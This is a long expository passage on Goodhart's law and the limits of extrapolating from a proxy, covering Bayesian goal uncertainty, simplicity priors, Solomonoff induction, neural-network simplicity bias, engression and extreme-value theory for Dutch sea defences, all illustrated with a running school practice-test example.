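A second objection is that *calibration* deals with much of regressional Goodhart. An estimator is calibrated if, among the cases where it predicts a given value, the average outcome equals that value. If options rated above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner will mark them down and may then prefer an option rated 0.989. But the learner needs to have seen many such options, so extreme values that it has rarely seen remain a problem.

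Bayesian learners are not always calibrated, even on common cases. Their guarantees often depend on *realizability*, the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those with positive prior probability. Suppose a learner tosses a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, one that it lands heads 25% of the time and the other that it lands heads 75% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the learner will be almost certain of one hypothesis, with odds of around 3¹⁰⁰ to 1. Both hypotheses are false, and if the tosses continue, the learner will repeatedly switch from being nearly certain of one to being nearly certain of the other.

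The school has the same problem if pupils start copying answers at five tests a week. It won't stop at four tests, whatever probabilities it assigns to the line and the curve, because copying is not among its hypotheses. A broader prior would help only if someone thought to include copying, or another hypothesis that makes similar predictions.

In the comments on Demski's post, Armstrong agreed that his own approach needs realizability. He hopes to secure it by defining human preferences as the output of a specified process, which would put the correct preferences in the set by definition, though the set would have to be enormous. He added that the system need not foresee every problem if it has a rule for recognizing problems as they arise. Demski was inclined to look for methods that do not need realizability, partly because people may not have an exact utility function for such a process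 to find.

Including the true goal does not guarantee that it will have much influence on the choice. Suppose we score outcomes from 0 to 1 on each possible goal, and the true goal has probability w. The best outcome for the true goal has an expected score of at least w, and the worst can have an expected score of up to 1 − w. If w is below ½, the worst outcome can therefore have the highest expected score. The threshold is the same for the school when every unit of learning is worth the same. If the curve is true but has a probability below 50%, the school sets more than 19.5 tests, and pupils learn less than those who took half a test a week last year.

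Demski thinks real cases should be better than this worst case, because plausible goals all have to fit the same evidence and so have a lot in common. But the overlap is mainly in familiar situations. A strong optimizer also searches unfamiliar ones, and it may find an option that scores extremely high under most of the candidate goals but terribly under the true goal.

He also gives the example of a machine that assigns a 50% probability to each of two goals, making paperclips and making staples. Suppose it has enough metal for 100 of either, or for some number of objects that work as both. If it can make 60 of these dual-purpose objects, it will, because their expected score is 60, while the expected score of making only paperclips is 50. If it can make only 40, it will use all its metal for either paperclips or staples. Uncertainty therefore leads to a compromise only when the compromise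 is efficient enough.

Armstrong replied that the ½ threshold applies only if the true goal is roughly linear in resources. If losing one important thing would sharply lower the true goal's value, a mixture that reflects this will usually protect that thing. The school's figures support him. With diminishing returns, the outcome at p = 5% is about 4 units below zero instead of 1,624, although pupils would still be worse off than last year.

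Manheim, who wrote the four-way classification with Garrabrant, agreed in the same thread that uncertainty alone cannot fix regressional or extremal failures, but he argued that it could help with causal ones. Acting on the real cause of a goal tends to raise all the measures that correlate with the goal, while acting on one measure tends to raise only that measure.

Suppose keenness leads pupils to take practice tests, read and do homework. Half of pupils do each of these now, and 90% would if all were keen. If a school's score is the average of the three percentages, making every pupil keen raises it by 40 points, while making practice tests compulsory raises it by only 17. But if the school can make all three activities compulsory, it gains 50 points and has no reason to care about keenness. Manheim's defence therefore works only if some part of the measure is hard to game.

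### Asking before acting

Another commenter argued that an uncertain optimizer would seek more information before doing anything unusual. This argument is strong in the school's case. With p at 5%, if the school found out that the curve is true, it could choose 10 tests instead of 190 and raise learning from −1,624 to 5. That possibility alone makes finding out worth about 81 units of learning in expectation, so a Bayesian school would first run the trial with 130 pupils at one to two tests a week.

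Demski accepts that uncertainty leads an optimizer to investigate, but eventually it gains too little from investigating to continue. It then maximizes a mixture of the remaining hypotheses with full effort. After the school's trial, these could include gentler curves and copying at five tests. He is therefore drawn to *quantilization*, in which a system picks at random from the best few per cent of ordinary actions. Under this approach, more certainty about the goal justifies stronger optimization, but no realistic amount of certainty justifies unlimited optimization.

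### Where the prior has to come from

None of this refutes the original argument for someone whose prior is right. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong went further and argued that anyone with a good reason to prefer a more cautious rule can build that reason into the mixture. A rule that guards only against the worst case may treat a variable with a tiny chance of mattering as though it certainly mattered.

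He also conceded that the Goodhart problem returns whenever designers omit a variable that matters. No function of only world GDP and human survival, for example, gives weight to happiness. The problem also returns if they treat an indispensable variable as one people would trade away. Getting the weights only roughly right usually does much less harm. The school's results follow this pattern. With diminishing returns included, lowering the curve's probability from 5% to 1% adds only five tests a week, but leaving out diminishing returns adds 167.

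The reply therefore works to the extent that people can write down the right kinds of hypothesis and give them sensible weights. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* lists several conditions, any one of which would let an optimizer reason effectively about a large set of policies. The optimizer could have a good prior over how good the policies are and know how noisy its estimates are. Its estimates could be very precise, or their errors could affect all policies in much the same way. Or the best policies could be better by more than the uncertainty. A correlation from the operating range does not establish any of these conditions for policies outside that range. The school's 5% has to come from elsewhere, perhaps teachers' experience or a general preference for simple hypotheses.

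## Simplicity priors

A school that doesn't trust its teachers' experience could base its prior on a general rule instead. The best-known rule is Occam's razor, which favors simpler hypotheses. A *simplicity prior* turns this preference into numerical weights. The *description length* of a hypothesis is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces its predictions. A hypothesis with description length L gets a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves its weight.

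Suppose we write the school's two hypotheses in the form a + bM + cM². The straight line has c = 0, while the curve needs a value for c, and it takes about ten bits to state a number to three digits. If the descriptions are otherwise equally long, the curve has a prior probability of 1 in 1,025. By the formula from the last section, expected learning then peaks at 9,738 practice tests a week, which is nearly one a minute. Learning at that point is about 9,250 if the line is true and −4.7 million if the curve is true. A school that gave the curve a probability of 5% would set only 190.5 tests, so the simplicity prior makes the risky extrapolation look much more attractive. (With diminishing returns, as before, the best choice is 35 tests, and learning is −26 if the curve is true.)

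The same thing will happen with many other proxies. The shortest hypothesis that fits the data is often that the goal keeps rising with the proxy, because describing a downturn takes at least one more number. Anyone who relies on simplicity therefore needs a reason to give simple hypotheses extra weight when predicting what happens at proxy values nobody has tried.

### Solomonoff's guarantee

The strongest candidate for such a reason comes from the American computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in 1964 to combine all the hypotheses that a computer can express. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) explains the idea with the example of someone who predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. The predictor gives each possible next digit a probability and, once the digit is known, receives a penalty called the *log loss*. The penalty is log₂(1/p), where p is the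 probability the predictor gave to the digit that occurred. It is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and ten bits for a probability of 1/1,024.

*Solomonoff induction* predicts with a weighted mixture of hypotheses:

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

Here μᵢ(x) is the probability that hypothesis i gives to the whole sequence x, and wᵢ is the prior weight of that hypothesis. No term is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x) for every i. Taking logarithms gives

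total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of hypothesis i + log₂(1/wᵢ)

With weights of 2^(−L), the last term is L. If the true process has a program of 100 bits, the mixture loses at most 100 bits more than someone who knew the process from the start. Over a million predictions, that is at most 0.0001 bits per prediction on average. This bound holds for every sequence, even one that an adversary chose.

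But the bound limits only the total loss, and all of it can fall on a single prediction. Suppose the school sets 9,738 tests and the curve is true. The school's mixture of line and curve then loses about ten bits more than a predictor who knew about the curve, nearly all of them on the first new results. After that, the school is almost certain of the curve. The bound has held, even though learning has fallen to −4.7 million.

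The bound also covers only predictions about what actually happens. Before it chooses, the school compares forecasts for 10 tests, 35 tests and 9,738 tests. It then sees the result of only the option it chose, and its forecasts for the others could be wrong by any amount. Solomonoff's guarantee is therefore much weaker for someone who uses the forecasts to pick an extreme option than for someone who only watches a sequence unfold.

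Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity has much to do with the guarantee. The derivation works for any positive weights, and if the school gave the curve a weight of one half, the bound for the curve would be one bit instead of ten. In his view, the mixture is reliable because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, and it is unclear what Occam's razor adds. The weights can't add up to more than 1, so in an infinite list most hypotheses must have tiny weights, and nearly all of those will have long descriptions. A defender of simplicity could cite this in reply, but it doesn't determine how the school should divide its belief between two particular hypotheses.

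### Simple in which language?

Description length depends on the language used. We can write the curve as M(1 − M/20), which has one constant to estimate, while the line, 0.95M + 0.0083, has two. In a language that uses ten bits for each estimated constant and none for the rest, the curve is ten bits shorter than the line. The school's best choice then falls from 9,738 tests to 10, although neither the data nor the preference for simplicity has changed.

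The usual reply is the *invariance theorem*. Any general-purpose programming language can run programs from any other through a translator, so description lengths in two languages differ by at most the length of the translator. Over a long enough sequence, this difference becomes negligible per digit. But Sterkenburg points out that, for any given sequence, one can make the difference as large as one likes by choosing the languages. A ten-bit translator would be remarkably short, yet a ten-bit difference in one direction or the other determines whether the school sets 10 tests or 9,738.

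As Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge, we can present any prior as a preference for simplicity. To do so, we choose a language that gives the shortest descriptions to whatever is most probable under the prior.

Another drawback of Solomonoff induction is that no computer can carry it out. Sterkenburg summarizes the philosopher Hilary Putnam's general argument for this kind of limit. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also produce a sequence in which every digit is one to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor loses at least one bit on every digit of that sequence, so no computable predictor can do well on every computable sequence.

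Defenders of Solomonoff induction often answer that the choice of language matters less because different versions agree in the long run, and that computers can run approximations to it. Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these answers conflict, because different computable approximations do not always converge. Someone who uses an approximation therefore can't appeal to convergence to excuse an arbitrary choice of language.

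### Simplicity relative to what we know

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that there is no absolute simplicity. They propose measuring *accessibility* instead, which is how briefly someone could specify a hypothesis given the information they already have. In their example, someone could specify the text of *Hamlet* with the full text, a compressed file or a short download command, but for a reader who has memorized the play, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough.

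To formalize this, they give Solomonoff's computer access to a store of data, q, which contains everything the predictor already has, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. A program's weight then depends on how long it needs to be when it can use this data. The store also includes known programming languages, so the initial choice of language matters less.

Their main theorem compares this predictor with any rival, whose code is p, on any sequence x:

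loss of the predictor − loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x | q) + constant

The term I(p : x | q) measures how much the rival's code helps to describe x for someone who already has q. Long code is not an advantage in itself, since a million random coin tosses would make the rival's code very long but are unlikely to help describe x. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create such useful information. A rival can therefore do much better only if it started with information about x that was missing from q, such as next year's sports results.

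This is a better basis for the school's prior than counting coefficients. If q includes studies of tired pupils, or timetables showing that tests take time away from lessons, the curve may well have a shorter description than the line. The school and its critics would then be arguing about what people know about tests and lessons rather than which formula looks simpler.

The theorem still does not make the extrapolation safe. Ebtekar and colleagues say that we cannot be sure their predictor will be accurate, only that no realistic alternative would be much better. If nobody has any information about what happens at 30 tests a week, their predictor can be badly wrong there, and so can the alternatives. Like Solomonoff's, their bound concerns the total loss on the observed sequence. It also contains a constant that depends on the choice of computer. They note that a suitable choice keeps this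 constant small, but a few bits can matter a great deal to the school.

### Simple models and simple classes

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that statisticians' reasons for preferring simplicity apply to classes of models. A class has low *capacity* if its members can fit only a limited range of possible data sets. If the best member of such a class fits the data well, it will probably do about as well on new cases from the same source.

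This guarantee is the same for a class of three extremely complicated models as for a class of three simple ones. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) have just one adjustable number, α, but the class has unlimited capacity because the curves can oscillate fast enough to fit the data.

Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single model, in any of the usual senses, with good generalization. The bound in Wilson's paper may look like such a theorem because it is tighter for hypotheses with more prior weight. They reply that bounds of this type are tight only when the models that fit the data also had substantial prior weight, which is an assumption about the problem. In their view, people now appeal to "simplicity" where they used to rely on a theorem. Even such a theorem, like Wilson's bound, might cover only cases similar to those in the data.

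### Simplicity bias in neural networks

Neural networks seem to be biased toward simple functions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues set a network's parameters at random many times and recorded which function it computed each time. According to Sterkenburg's summary, the probability of each function roughly followed 2^(−K), where K is higher the less a standard compression method can shrink the function's outputs. Mingard and colleagues suggest that this bias would help explain why networks generalize well if real data are simple in the same sense. Sterkenburg finds this interesting but considers it only a starting point, because researchers still have to work out which kinds of data suit the bias.

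Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested when the preference leads networks to rely on a misleading feature. Their networks had to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The shape of the digit determined the answer, but its colour was also correlated with the answer, and colour is easier to learn. They predicted that a network would use whichever feature gives the smallest total of

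description length + N × (bits needed per image to correct its predictions)

where N is the number of training images. A network should therefore switch from a simple feature to a more complex and more accurate one at

N = extra description length / bits saved per image

For example, if shape takes 1,000 more bits to describe than colour but saves 0.1 bits per image, the network should switch from colour to shape at 10,000 images. Across the settings Marty and colleagues tried, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, they estimated description length from how quickly networks learned each feature on its own, so the experiment supports a measure of what is simple for a particular kind of network, rather than of simplicity in general.

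The preference for simplicity was harmful in this experiment when data were scarce, because it led the networks to rely on colour. In another version, it favoured shape, the reliable feature. Each image in that version also had a small watermark, which helped predict the answer in the training data but would be unreliable elsewhere. The watermarks were harder to learn than the shapes, so the networks relied on shape at first and switched to the watermarks with more data.

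Networks can also rely on simple features when other features predict better. According to *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), networks that classify textures tend to rely on a few low-frequency components of an image, which capture its broad patterns, even though the high-frequency components predict the answer better. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) finds that the best strength of simplicity bias depends on the task. For example, the best strength for recognizing unfamiliar kinds of images differs from the best strength for resisting deliberately misleading ones.

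The worst case for a proxy is when the complex feature saves no bits in the operating range, because then no number of images will make the network switch to it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes such an experiment, run in 2020 by Shah and colleagues. Each example joined a picture of a digit to a photograph of a vehicle. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photograph made no difference. Larger networks, combinations of several networks and special training methods did not help. But the 2026 paper reports that networks do respond to the photographs if one keeps only the strongest components in a spectral analysis of what they learn.

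The same formula gives the number of pupils needed to overcome the school's ten-bit preference for the line. If the curve is true, each pupil in last year's range of 0 to 1 tests a week adds only about 0.00025 bits of evidence for it, so the school would need roughly 40,000 pupils. In a trial at one to two tests a week, it would need about 170.

### Simple laws that predict a turning point

Simplicity can also count in favour of a downturn. Suppose someone films many balls thrown straight up, but only for the first half-second, while they are still rising. The film is blurry, so each measured height is off by about half a metre. For any single throw, the shortest adequate description is a straight line. But one constant for gravity improves the fit for every throw, and the description needs to include its ten bits only once. After about 420 measurements in total, the law with gravity describes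 the whole collection in fewer bits than straight lines do. It also implies that a ball thrown at 20 metres per second will stop rising after about two seconds, although nobody has filmed a ball for that long.

Similarly, "the sun rises every day" is the shortest summary of past mornings. But as Ebtekar and colleagues mention in a footnote, the sun may one day become a red giant and engulf the Earth, or shrink to a white dwarf as the Earth drifts away. Physicists expect sunrises to end because they use laws that also explain other stars, and those laws describe all the observations together more briefly than separate rules for each would.

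The simplest explanation of a proxy's own record may be a rising line, even if the simplest explanation of a wider body of evidence includes a peak. Wider evidence would support the school's curve if the curve's constant also explained what happens when sport or homework takes time away from lessons, but not if the constant appears only in the practice-test data.

### Preferences and mistakes

Simplicity helps even less when people try to infer the goal itself from behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for inferring what someone is trying to achieve from what she does. But her behaviour depends both on what she wants and on how well she pursues it. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), prove that behaviour alone is not enough to separate the two. They also show that a reasonable simplicity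 prior cannot distinguish the true combination of the two from others that would lead to very bad decisions.

Suppose a pupil spends every evening on practice tests. Here are three explanations:

- She wants to learn and mistakenly thinks that practice tests are the best way.
- She wants to do practice tests and is choosing perfectly.
- She wants to avoid learning and always chooses whatever she thinks will serve that aim worst.

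All three explanations can predict exactly the same behaviour. The second may well be the shortest, because it treats the proxy as the goal and so has no mistake to describe. A machine that accepted it would give her even more tests. The third, absurd-looking explanation takes only a few more bits than the first, because it reverses two signs, one for what she wants and one for how she chooses. The 2018 paper includes explanations of this kind, in which the inferred reward is the exact opposite of the true one.

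More observations can't show which of the three explanations is right, whereas a trial at one to two tests a week can separate the line from the curve. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the paper, compares this with two theories of gravity that will always make identical predictions. Data will never change the theories' relative probability, but this doesn't matter in practice because both predict equally well. With preferences, the choice of explanation does matter, since someone who wants to help the pupil would act very differently under the three explanations.

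Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people need to add simple normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply. One example is that if the pupil later regrets an evening of practice tests, she probably made a mistake. Most people would accept this because of what they think regret means. Her behavior alone could not establish it, since an explanation that assumes she never makes mistakes could predict her regret just as well.

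## Structural assumptions that support extrapolation

The school can rule out some hypotheses, instead of weighting them by simplicity, by assuming a form for the relation between practice tests and learning. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, measure how much such an assumption helps. They find the largest possible gap, within a distance δ of the operating range, between any two functions that satisfy the assumption and agree throughout that range. For straight lines the gap is zero at any distance, because two lines that agree on a range agree everywhere. Most assumptions leave a gap that grows with δ. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) recommends reporting the highest and lowest values an assumption allows, rather than a single prediction. These two values are equal inside the range, so the method changes nothing there.

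### Limits on slope and curvature

Suppose the school assumes only that one more test a week never changes average learning by more than L units. After δ extra tests a week, the highest and lowest possible values of average learning would differ by 2Lδ, because learning could rise or fall by up to L per test. If L is 1 and average learning at M = 1 is 0.95, learning at M = 2 is between −0.05 and 1.95. The school knows the most it could lose from each extra test, but it can't be sure that an extra test would help, because the lowest possible value starts falling immediately.

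A limit on curvature does better near the range. Take the earlier example, where the slope at M = 1 is 0.9 and changes by at most 0.1 for each additional weekly test. In the worst case it falls steadily, so that at M it is 0.9 − 0.1(M − 1). Adding up this slope from 1 to M gives

G(M) − G(1) ≥ 0.9(M − 1) − 0.05(M − 1)² = (M − 1)(0.9 − 0.05(M − 1))

The right-hand side is positive until M − 1 reaches 18, so learning stays above its level at M = 1 until M = 19, which is 19 times the highest value in the records. At M = 2 the limit puts learning between 1.80 and 1.90, a far narrower range than the slope limit gave, though beyond M = 21 the slope limit gives the narrower range. The school's curved hypothesis is exactly the worst case, with learning peaking at 10 tests and returning to 0.95 at 19.

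In general, the guarantee holds past the range for a distance of twice the slope at the boundary divided by the curvature limit. The correlation does not determine either number. It was 0.81 for both the line, which has no curvature, and the curve, which has a curvature of 0.1.

With 100 pupils, a straight-line fit to the records estimates the slope with a standard error of about 0.07. If the true slope is two standard errors lower than the estimate, the guarantee ends at about 16 tests instead of 19. But the records cannot confirm that the curvature limit is high enough, because it must also hold at values of M that no pupil has tried. They could only show that it is too low, if learning already bends more sharply than the limit allows between 0 and 1 test a week. If pupils start copying answers at five tests, both the limit and the guarantee are wrong at that point.

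### Monotonicity, additivity and symmetry

A relation is *monotone* if it never reverses direction, which here means that learning never falls as tests increase. This tells us the direction of the effect but not its size. Shen and Meinshausen's gap is infinite for monotone functions, because learning could stay flat beyond the range or rise arbitrarily steeply. Limiting the slope to L reduces the gap to Lδ at a distance δ beyond the range.

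Arguments about a proxy are usually about whether monotonicity holds. For example, assuming that more tests never reduce average learning already rules out the possibility that a school does harm by setting too many. Data can refute monotonicity within the observed range but can't confirm it beyond that. Even if scouts had found that taller players were better at every height they had recorded, Kösen would still have been too tall to play.

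*Additivity* means that the effects of two quantities add up. It helps predict the effects of new combinations of familiar values. Suppose one test a week raises learning by 0.95 among pupils without a tutor, and a tutor raises it by 0.5 among pupils who take no tests. Under additivity, a pupil with both gains 1.45, even if the school has never had such a pupil. The prediction fails if tests and tutoring take time from the same evening, but the school can check by giving both to a few pupils. Additivity can't predict the effect of 30 tests a week, because that value is itself new. According to Shen and Meinshausen, a 2023 study by Dong and Ma on additive functions likewise assumes that the distribution of each variable, taken separately, does not shift much.

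A *symmetry* is a change that leaves the relation the same. If a pattern repeats exactly, one full cycle determines all the others, so assuming this symmetry supports extrapolation to any distance. Aguilar and colleagues tested whether neural networks would learn such a symmetry from data. The correct label for each item in a sequence depended only on its position in a repeating cycle, and training covered four full cycles. Networks of three designs learned these almost perfectly. On two further cycles, networks that received each position as a point on a circle of the right period had average error rates of 0.2% or less. With two common ways of representing position, the networks were wrong at least 96% of the time, close to the 99.6% expected from guessing. Some other networks could have learned the right period, but training did not reliably find it, so most of the networks needed the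 symmetry built in even though it was visible in the data.

### Engression

Statisticians usually assume that noise enters after the relation has done its work, so that G = g(M) + noise. Engression, Shen and Meinshausen's method, assumes instead that

G = g(M + noise)

and that g is strictly monotone. Suppose the school's records misstate how much pupils practise, because some do extra tests at home and others leave theirs unfinished. A pupil with one recorded test a week may really be doing 1.5. Her learning is then evidence about 1.5 tests, a value that appears nowhere in the records. If the noise were luck in the final exam, her result would be evidence only about one test.

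If more practice always means more learning, then among pupils with one recorded test, those with the best results must have done the most extra practice. Engression keeps this information by fitting the whole distribution of results for each number of recorded tests. Ordinary regression discards it by fitting only the average or another single summary.

Shen and Meinshausen prove that, with unlimited data and a curved relation, engression recovers g exactly up to the highest recorded value plus the largest value of the noise. If unrecorded practice never exceeds 0.5 tests a week, the school can learn about M up to 1.5 tests. More noise extends this range, contrary to its usual effect. But to learn about 30 tests a week, the school would need pupils who do 29 unrecorded tests a week.

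In this basic form, the fitted relation can level off but never turn down. Engression can therefore help the school estimate how quickly the gains from extra tests shrink, but it cannot show that extra tests do harm. The school can partly check where the noise enters. If it enters before the relation is applied and the relation is curved, results vary more where the relation is steep. An equal spread at every M suggests that the noise is added afterward or that the relation is a straight line.

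Shen and Meinshausen also examine what happens when the noise assumption is wrong, using a quadratic relation observed at only two values of the predictor. Engression then fits a straight line through the average outcomes at those two values. They call this a useful fallback because ordinary regression could predict almost anything outside those values. But when the line rises, it offers little reassurance to someone who fears a downturn.

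One study tested engression, a regression method, on pairs of variables from fields such as climate science, biology and public health. In each of 590 configurations, the methods were trained on the lower or upper part of one variable's range and used to predict the rest. Engression's squared error was more than double that of the best method in only 3% of cases, compared with 11% for linear regression and 9% or 25% for ordinary neural networks, depending on which error the networks minimized. Linear regression often came second, perhaps because many real relationships are nearly straight just outside the training range.

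This is good evidence that engression suits ordinary data, but nobody in these datasets had raised the predictor to get a better score. A more general assumption is safer but supports weaker extrapolation. *Progression* (2024) presents a method based on a broader principle and acknowledges that engression will be more effective wherever engression's noise model holds.

### Building in a scientific law

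An assumption can also be as specific as a law of nature. Aguilar and colleagues compared models with and without such knowledge in four fields, testing them only on cases unlike the training data. The first two rows of the table give average relative error. The last two give the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Task | Assumption built in | Without it | With it |
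|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reaction rates | Rates depend on the product of two concentrations | 24.4% error | 0.0% error |
| Orbital periods of planets | Kepler's third law | 79.0% error | 3.8% error |
| Detecting genes in DNA | Genes are written in three-letter words | 0.46–0.82 | 0.75–0.96 |
| Detecting tumours in tissue images | How dyes absorb light | 0.75 | 0.98 |

The chemistry data came from a simulation. The models were trained on concentrations between 0.4 and 1.2 and tested on concentrations from 0 to 2. Linear regression with the product term recovered the equation's constants exactly.

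The researchers trained on 1,881 planets that orbit their stars at less than half the Earth's distance from the Sun, then predicted the orbital periods of 481 that orbit farther out. Under Kepler's law, the period is proportional to the distance to the power 1.5 and the star's mass to the power −0.5. A linear fit to the logarithms estimated these powers as 1.493 and −0.493. But astronomers often measure a planet's period first and calculate its distance from Kepler's law, so the test may be partly circular.

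The gene detectors were trained on yeast and tested on five other organisms, including the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Their built-in features captured the repeating three-letter pattern of genes, the rarity of stop codons inside them and the mix of amino acids they encode. These features also improved results on yeast, from 0.75 to 0.96, so the test does not isolate their effect on extrapolation.

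The tumour detector was trained on images from three hospitals, where it scored 0.998, and tested on images from a fourth, which stained its samples differently. Converting every image to a common stain, using a physical model of the dyes, closed most of the gap in score. Standardizing the colours of each image separately, a much cruder method, also closed most of it, with a score of 0.987. The useful assumption was probably just that overall colour does not matter.

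Aguilar and colleagues conclude that the right features are necessary but not sufficient. With the correct product term, a neural network had an error of 16.9% on the chemistry task because it did not use the fact that the remaining relation was linear. A network given the correct logarithms still had an error of 60.9% on the planetary task. In a separate benchmark with d periodic variables, success also required roughly 4ᵈ training cases, which is 256 for four variables and about 65,000 for eight.

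The researchers knew each of these laws before they began, and the evidence for them came from outside the training data. Kepler based his law on planets from Mercury to Saturn, most of them far beyond half the Earth's distance from the Sun. Building in his law therefore added evidence about distant orbits that the dataset lacked. A school has no comparable law about practice tests to build in.

### Extreme-value theory and the Dutch coast

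In 1953 a North Sea storm surge killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands, according to Embrechts, Hofert and Chavez-Demoulin in *Risk Revealed*. Dutch sea defences now have to withstand floods much rarer than any in the records. The standards allow coastal flooding no more than once in 5,000 to 1,000,000 years, depending on the location (de Valk and van den Brink, 2025, *An appraisal of the value of simulated weather data*), but water-level measurements go back at most about 140 years. A record of that length has only a 1.4% chance of containing a level exceeded on average once in 10,000 years.

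Extreme-value theory gives engineers a way to extrapolate. Its central result here is the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. Choose a threshold u and look only at how far the water rises above it. For a very wide class of distributions, as u gets higher,

P(X > u + x | X > u) ≈ (1 + γx/s)^(−1/γ)

where s sets the scale and γ the shape of the tail. If γ is positive, the tail follows a power law. If γ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−x/s). If γ is negative, there is a level the water can never exceed. The theorem does for extremes roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages, since most details of the original distribution stop mattering. Engineers can estimate s and γ from the fairly high levels that occur every few years and use the same formula for much higher ones.

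If the water exceeds u once a year on average, the level it exceeds once in T years is

u + (s/γ)(Tᵞ − 1), or u + s · log T when γ = 0

Small errors in γ hardly matter within a century but matter a great deal over 10,000 years. With illustrative values of 2 metres for u and 0.3 metres for s, the levels are:

| Shape γ | Once in 100 years | Once in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 3.1 m | 3.8 m |
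| 0 | 3.4 m | 4.8 m |
| 0.1 | 3.8 m | 6.5 m |

The real uncertainty is about as large. For many years, Dutch engineers relied on a 1993 study by Dillingh and colleagues, whose 95% confidence interval for the 10,000-year water level at Hoek van Holland ran from 3.1 to 6.9 metres above the national reference level. One storm could noticeably change such estimates. De Valk and van den Brink now estimate that the 1953 water level there has a yearly chance of 0.0011, or about once in 900 years. Earlier studies gave a higher chance because the 1953 storm itself influenced their estimates of the tail's shape.

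De Valk and van den Brink instead estimate the shape from more than 8,000 years of simulated weather and use the real measurements only for the location and scale. This reduces the uncertainty in the level exceeded once in 10 million years by a factor of 2.4 on average. They admit that their allowance for simulation errors is crude.

The method assumes that the tail is regular, which in practice means that the same process produces both ordinary and extreme storms. This assumption is well supported for the Dutch coast. The dangerous surges there come from extratropical cyclones, large mid-latitude storms that vary continuously in strength and show no sign of changing character at some threshold. Climate models that differ in resolution and in how they treat the air near the sea also produce closely matching tail shapes.

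De Valk and van den Brink describe several ways the assumption could fail elsewhere or later. The data may mix two populations, as rainfall records do when they include both weather fronts and thunderstorms. The physics may change, as it does when waves grow high enough to break in shallow water. A changing climate may bring new kinds of storms, such as former tropical cyclones. Human heights also mix populations, as Kösen's tumour shows.

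I think the Dutch case is a successful extrapolation, even though nobody can wait 10,000 years to check it. The engineers have a theorem, a physical reason to believe its condition holds, and an interval that reflects their uncertainty. If the interval is wide, they can build the dikes higher, much as a school could set fewer tests.

Extrapolation is harder for proxies than for storms for two reasons. First, optimizing a proxy changes the distribution of cases, whereas building a sea wall does not change the storms. Second, the theorem describes only one variable at a time. It could help an investor estimate how often luck produces huge returns, but whether the managers with those returns are also highly skilled depends on the tail dependence between skill and returns.

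### Wrong assumptions that fit the data

A structural assumption can be wrong and still fit the observed cases very well. Aguilar and colleagues also searched for short formulas for the planets' periods, using different versions of the distance and the star's mass. The table gives the normalized squared errors for three of these formulas.

| Inputs | Training planets | Planets farther out |
|---|---|---|
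| Logarithms of distance and mass | 0.0007 | 0.012 |
| Logarithm of distance, mass itself | 0.0008 | 2.74 |
| Logarithm of distance only | 0.0041 | 0.15 |

The first formula has the form of Kepler's law, and the third ignores mass. The second fits the training planets almost as well as the first and five times as well as the third, but on the planets farther out, its error is 18 times that of the third. An astronomer choosing between the second and third formulas on the training planets alone would have picked the one that extrapolates worse.

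The benchmark with periodic variables gave a similar result. When the researchers applied the correct transformation to only some of four variables, the typical error outside the training range was between 0.50 and 0.60, compared with 0.35 when they transformed none. Getting more of the structure right therefore does not always make predictions more accurate.

The second formula conflicts with Newton's theory of gravity, which implies that the period is a product of powers of distance and mass. The effects of distance and mass therefore add only if both enter the formula as logarithms.

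## Causal and mechanistic knowledge

An astronomer who knew Newton's theory could have rejected the misleading formula without observing any distant planets, because the theory explains what holds planets in their orbits. A *mechanism* is the process by which one quantity produces another. Someone who understands the mechanism connecting a proxy to its goal also knows what would stop it from working, so she can often predict which kinds of optimization will break the connection.

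### What has to stay the same

The philosopher James Woodward calls a relation *invariant* under an intervention if it still holds afterwards. Suppose a 1 kg weight stretches a spring by 5 cm and a 2 kg weight stretches it by 10 cm. The relation is causal, because we can change the spring's length by changing the weight. But a 100 kg weight will deform or snap the spring instead of stretching it by 5 metres. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, notes that Woodward's account allows for this, since a causal model may apply under some interventions but not others. So even if a school knows that practice tests cause learning, it does not know whether 30 tests a week will help.

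An engineer can estimate the spring's limit without overloading it, because she knows that the limit depends on the metal, which people have tested in other objects. She could not learn the limit from a record of this one spring under light weights.

The effect of a change also depends on the surroundings. Weinberger uses the gas law, by which pressure times volume is proportional to temperature. In a rigid sealed container, doubling the absolute temperature doubles the pressure. Under a piston that moves freely, it doubles the volume and leaves the pressure unchanged. Someone who had studied only rigid containers would find a perfect correlation between temperature and pressure, and would wrongly expect heating to raise the pressure under the piston. To predict the effect of heating, he needs to know whether the walls can move. Reiss (2017) makes a similar point about economies, where the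 effect of extra money on prices depends on the banking system and on how the society sets its prices.

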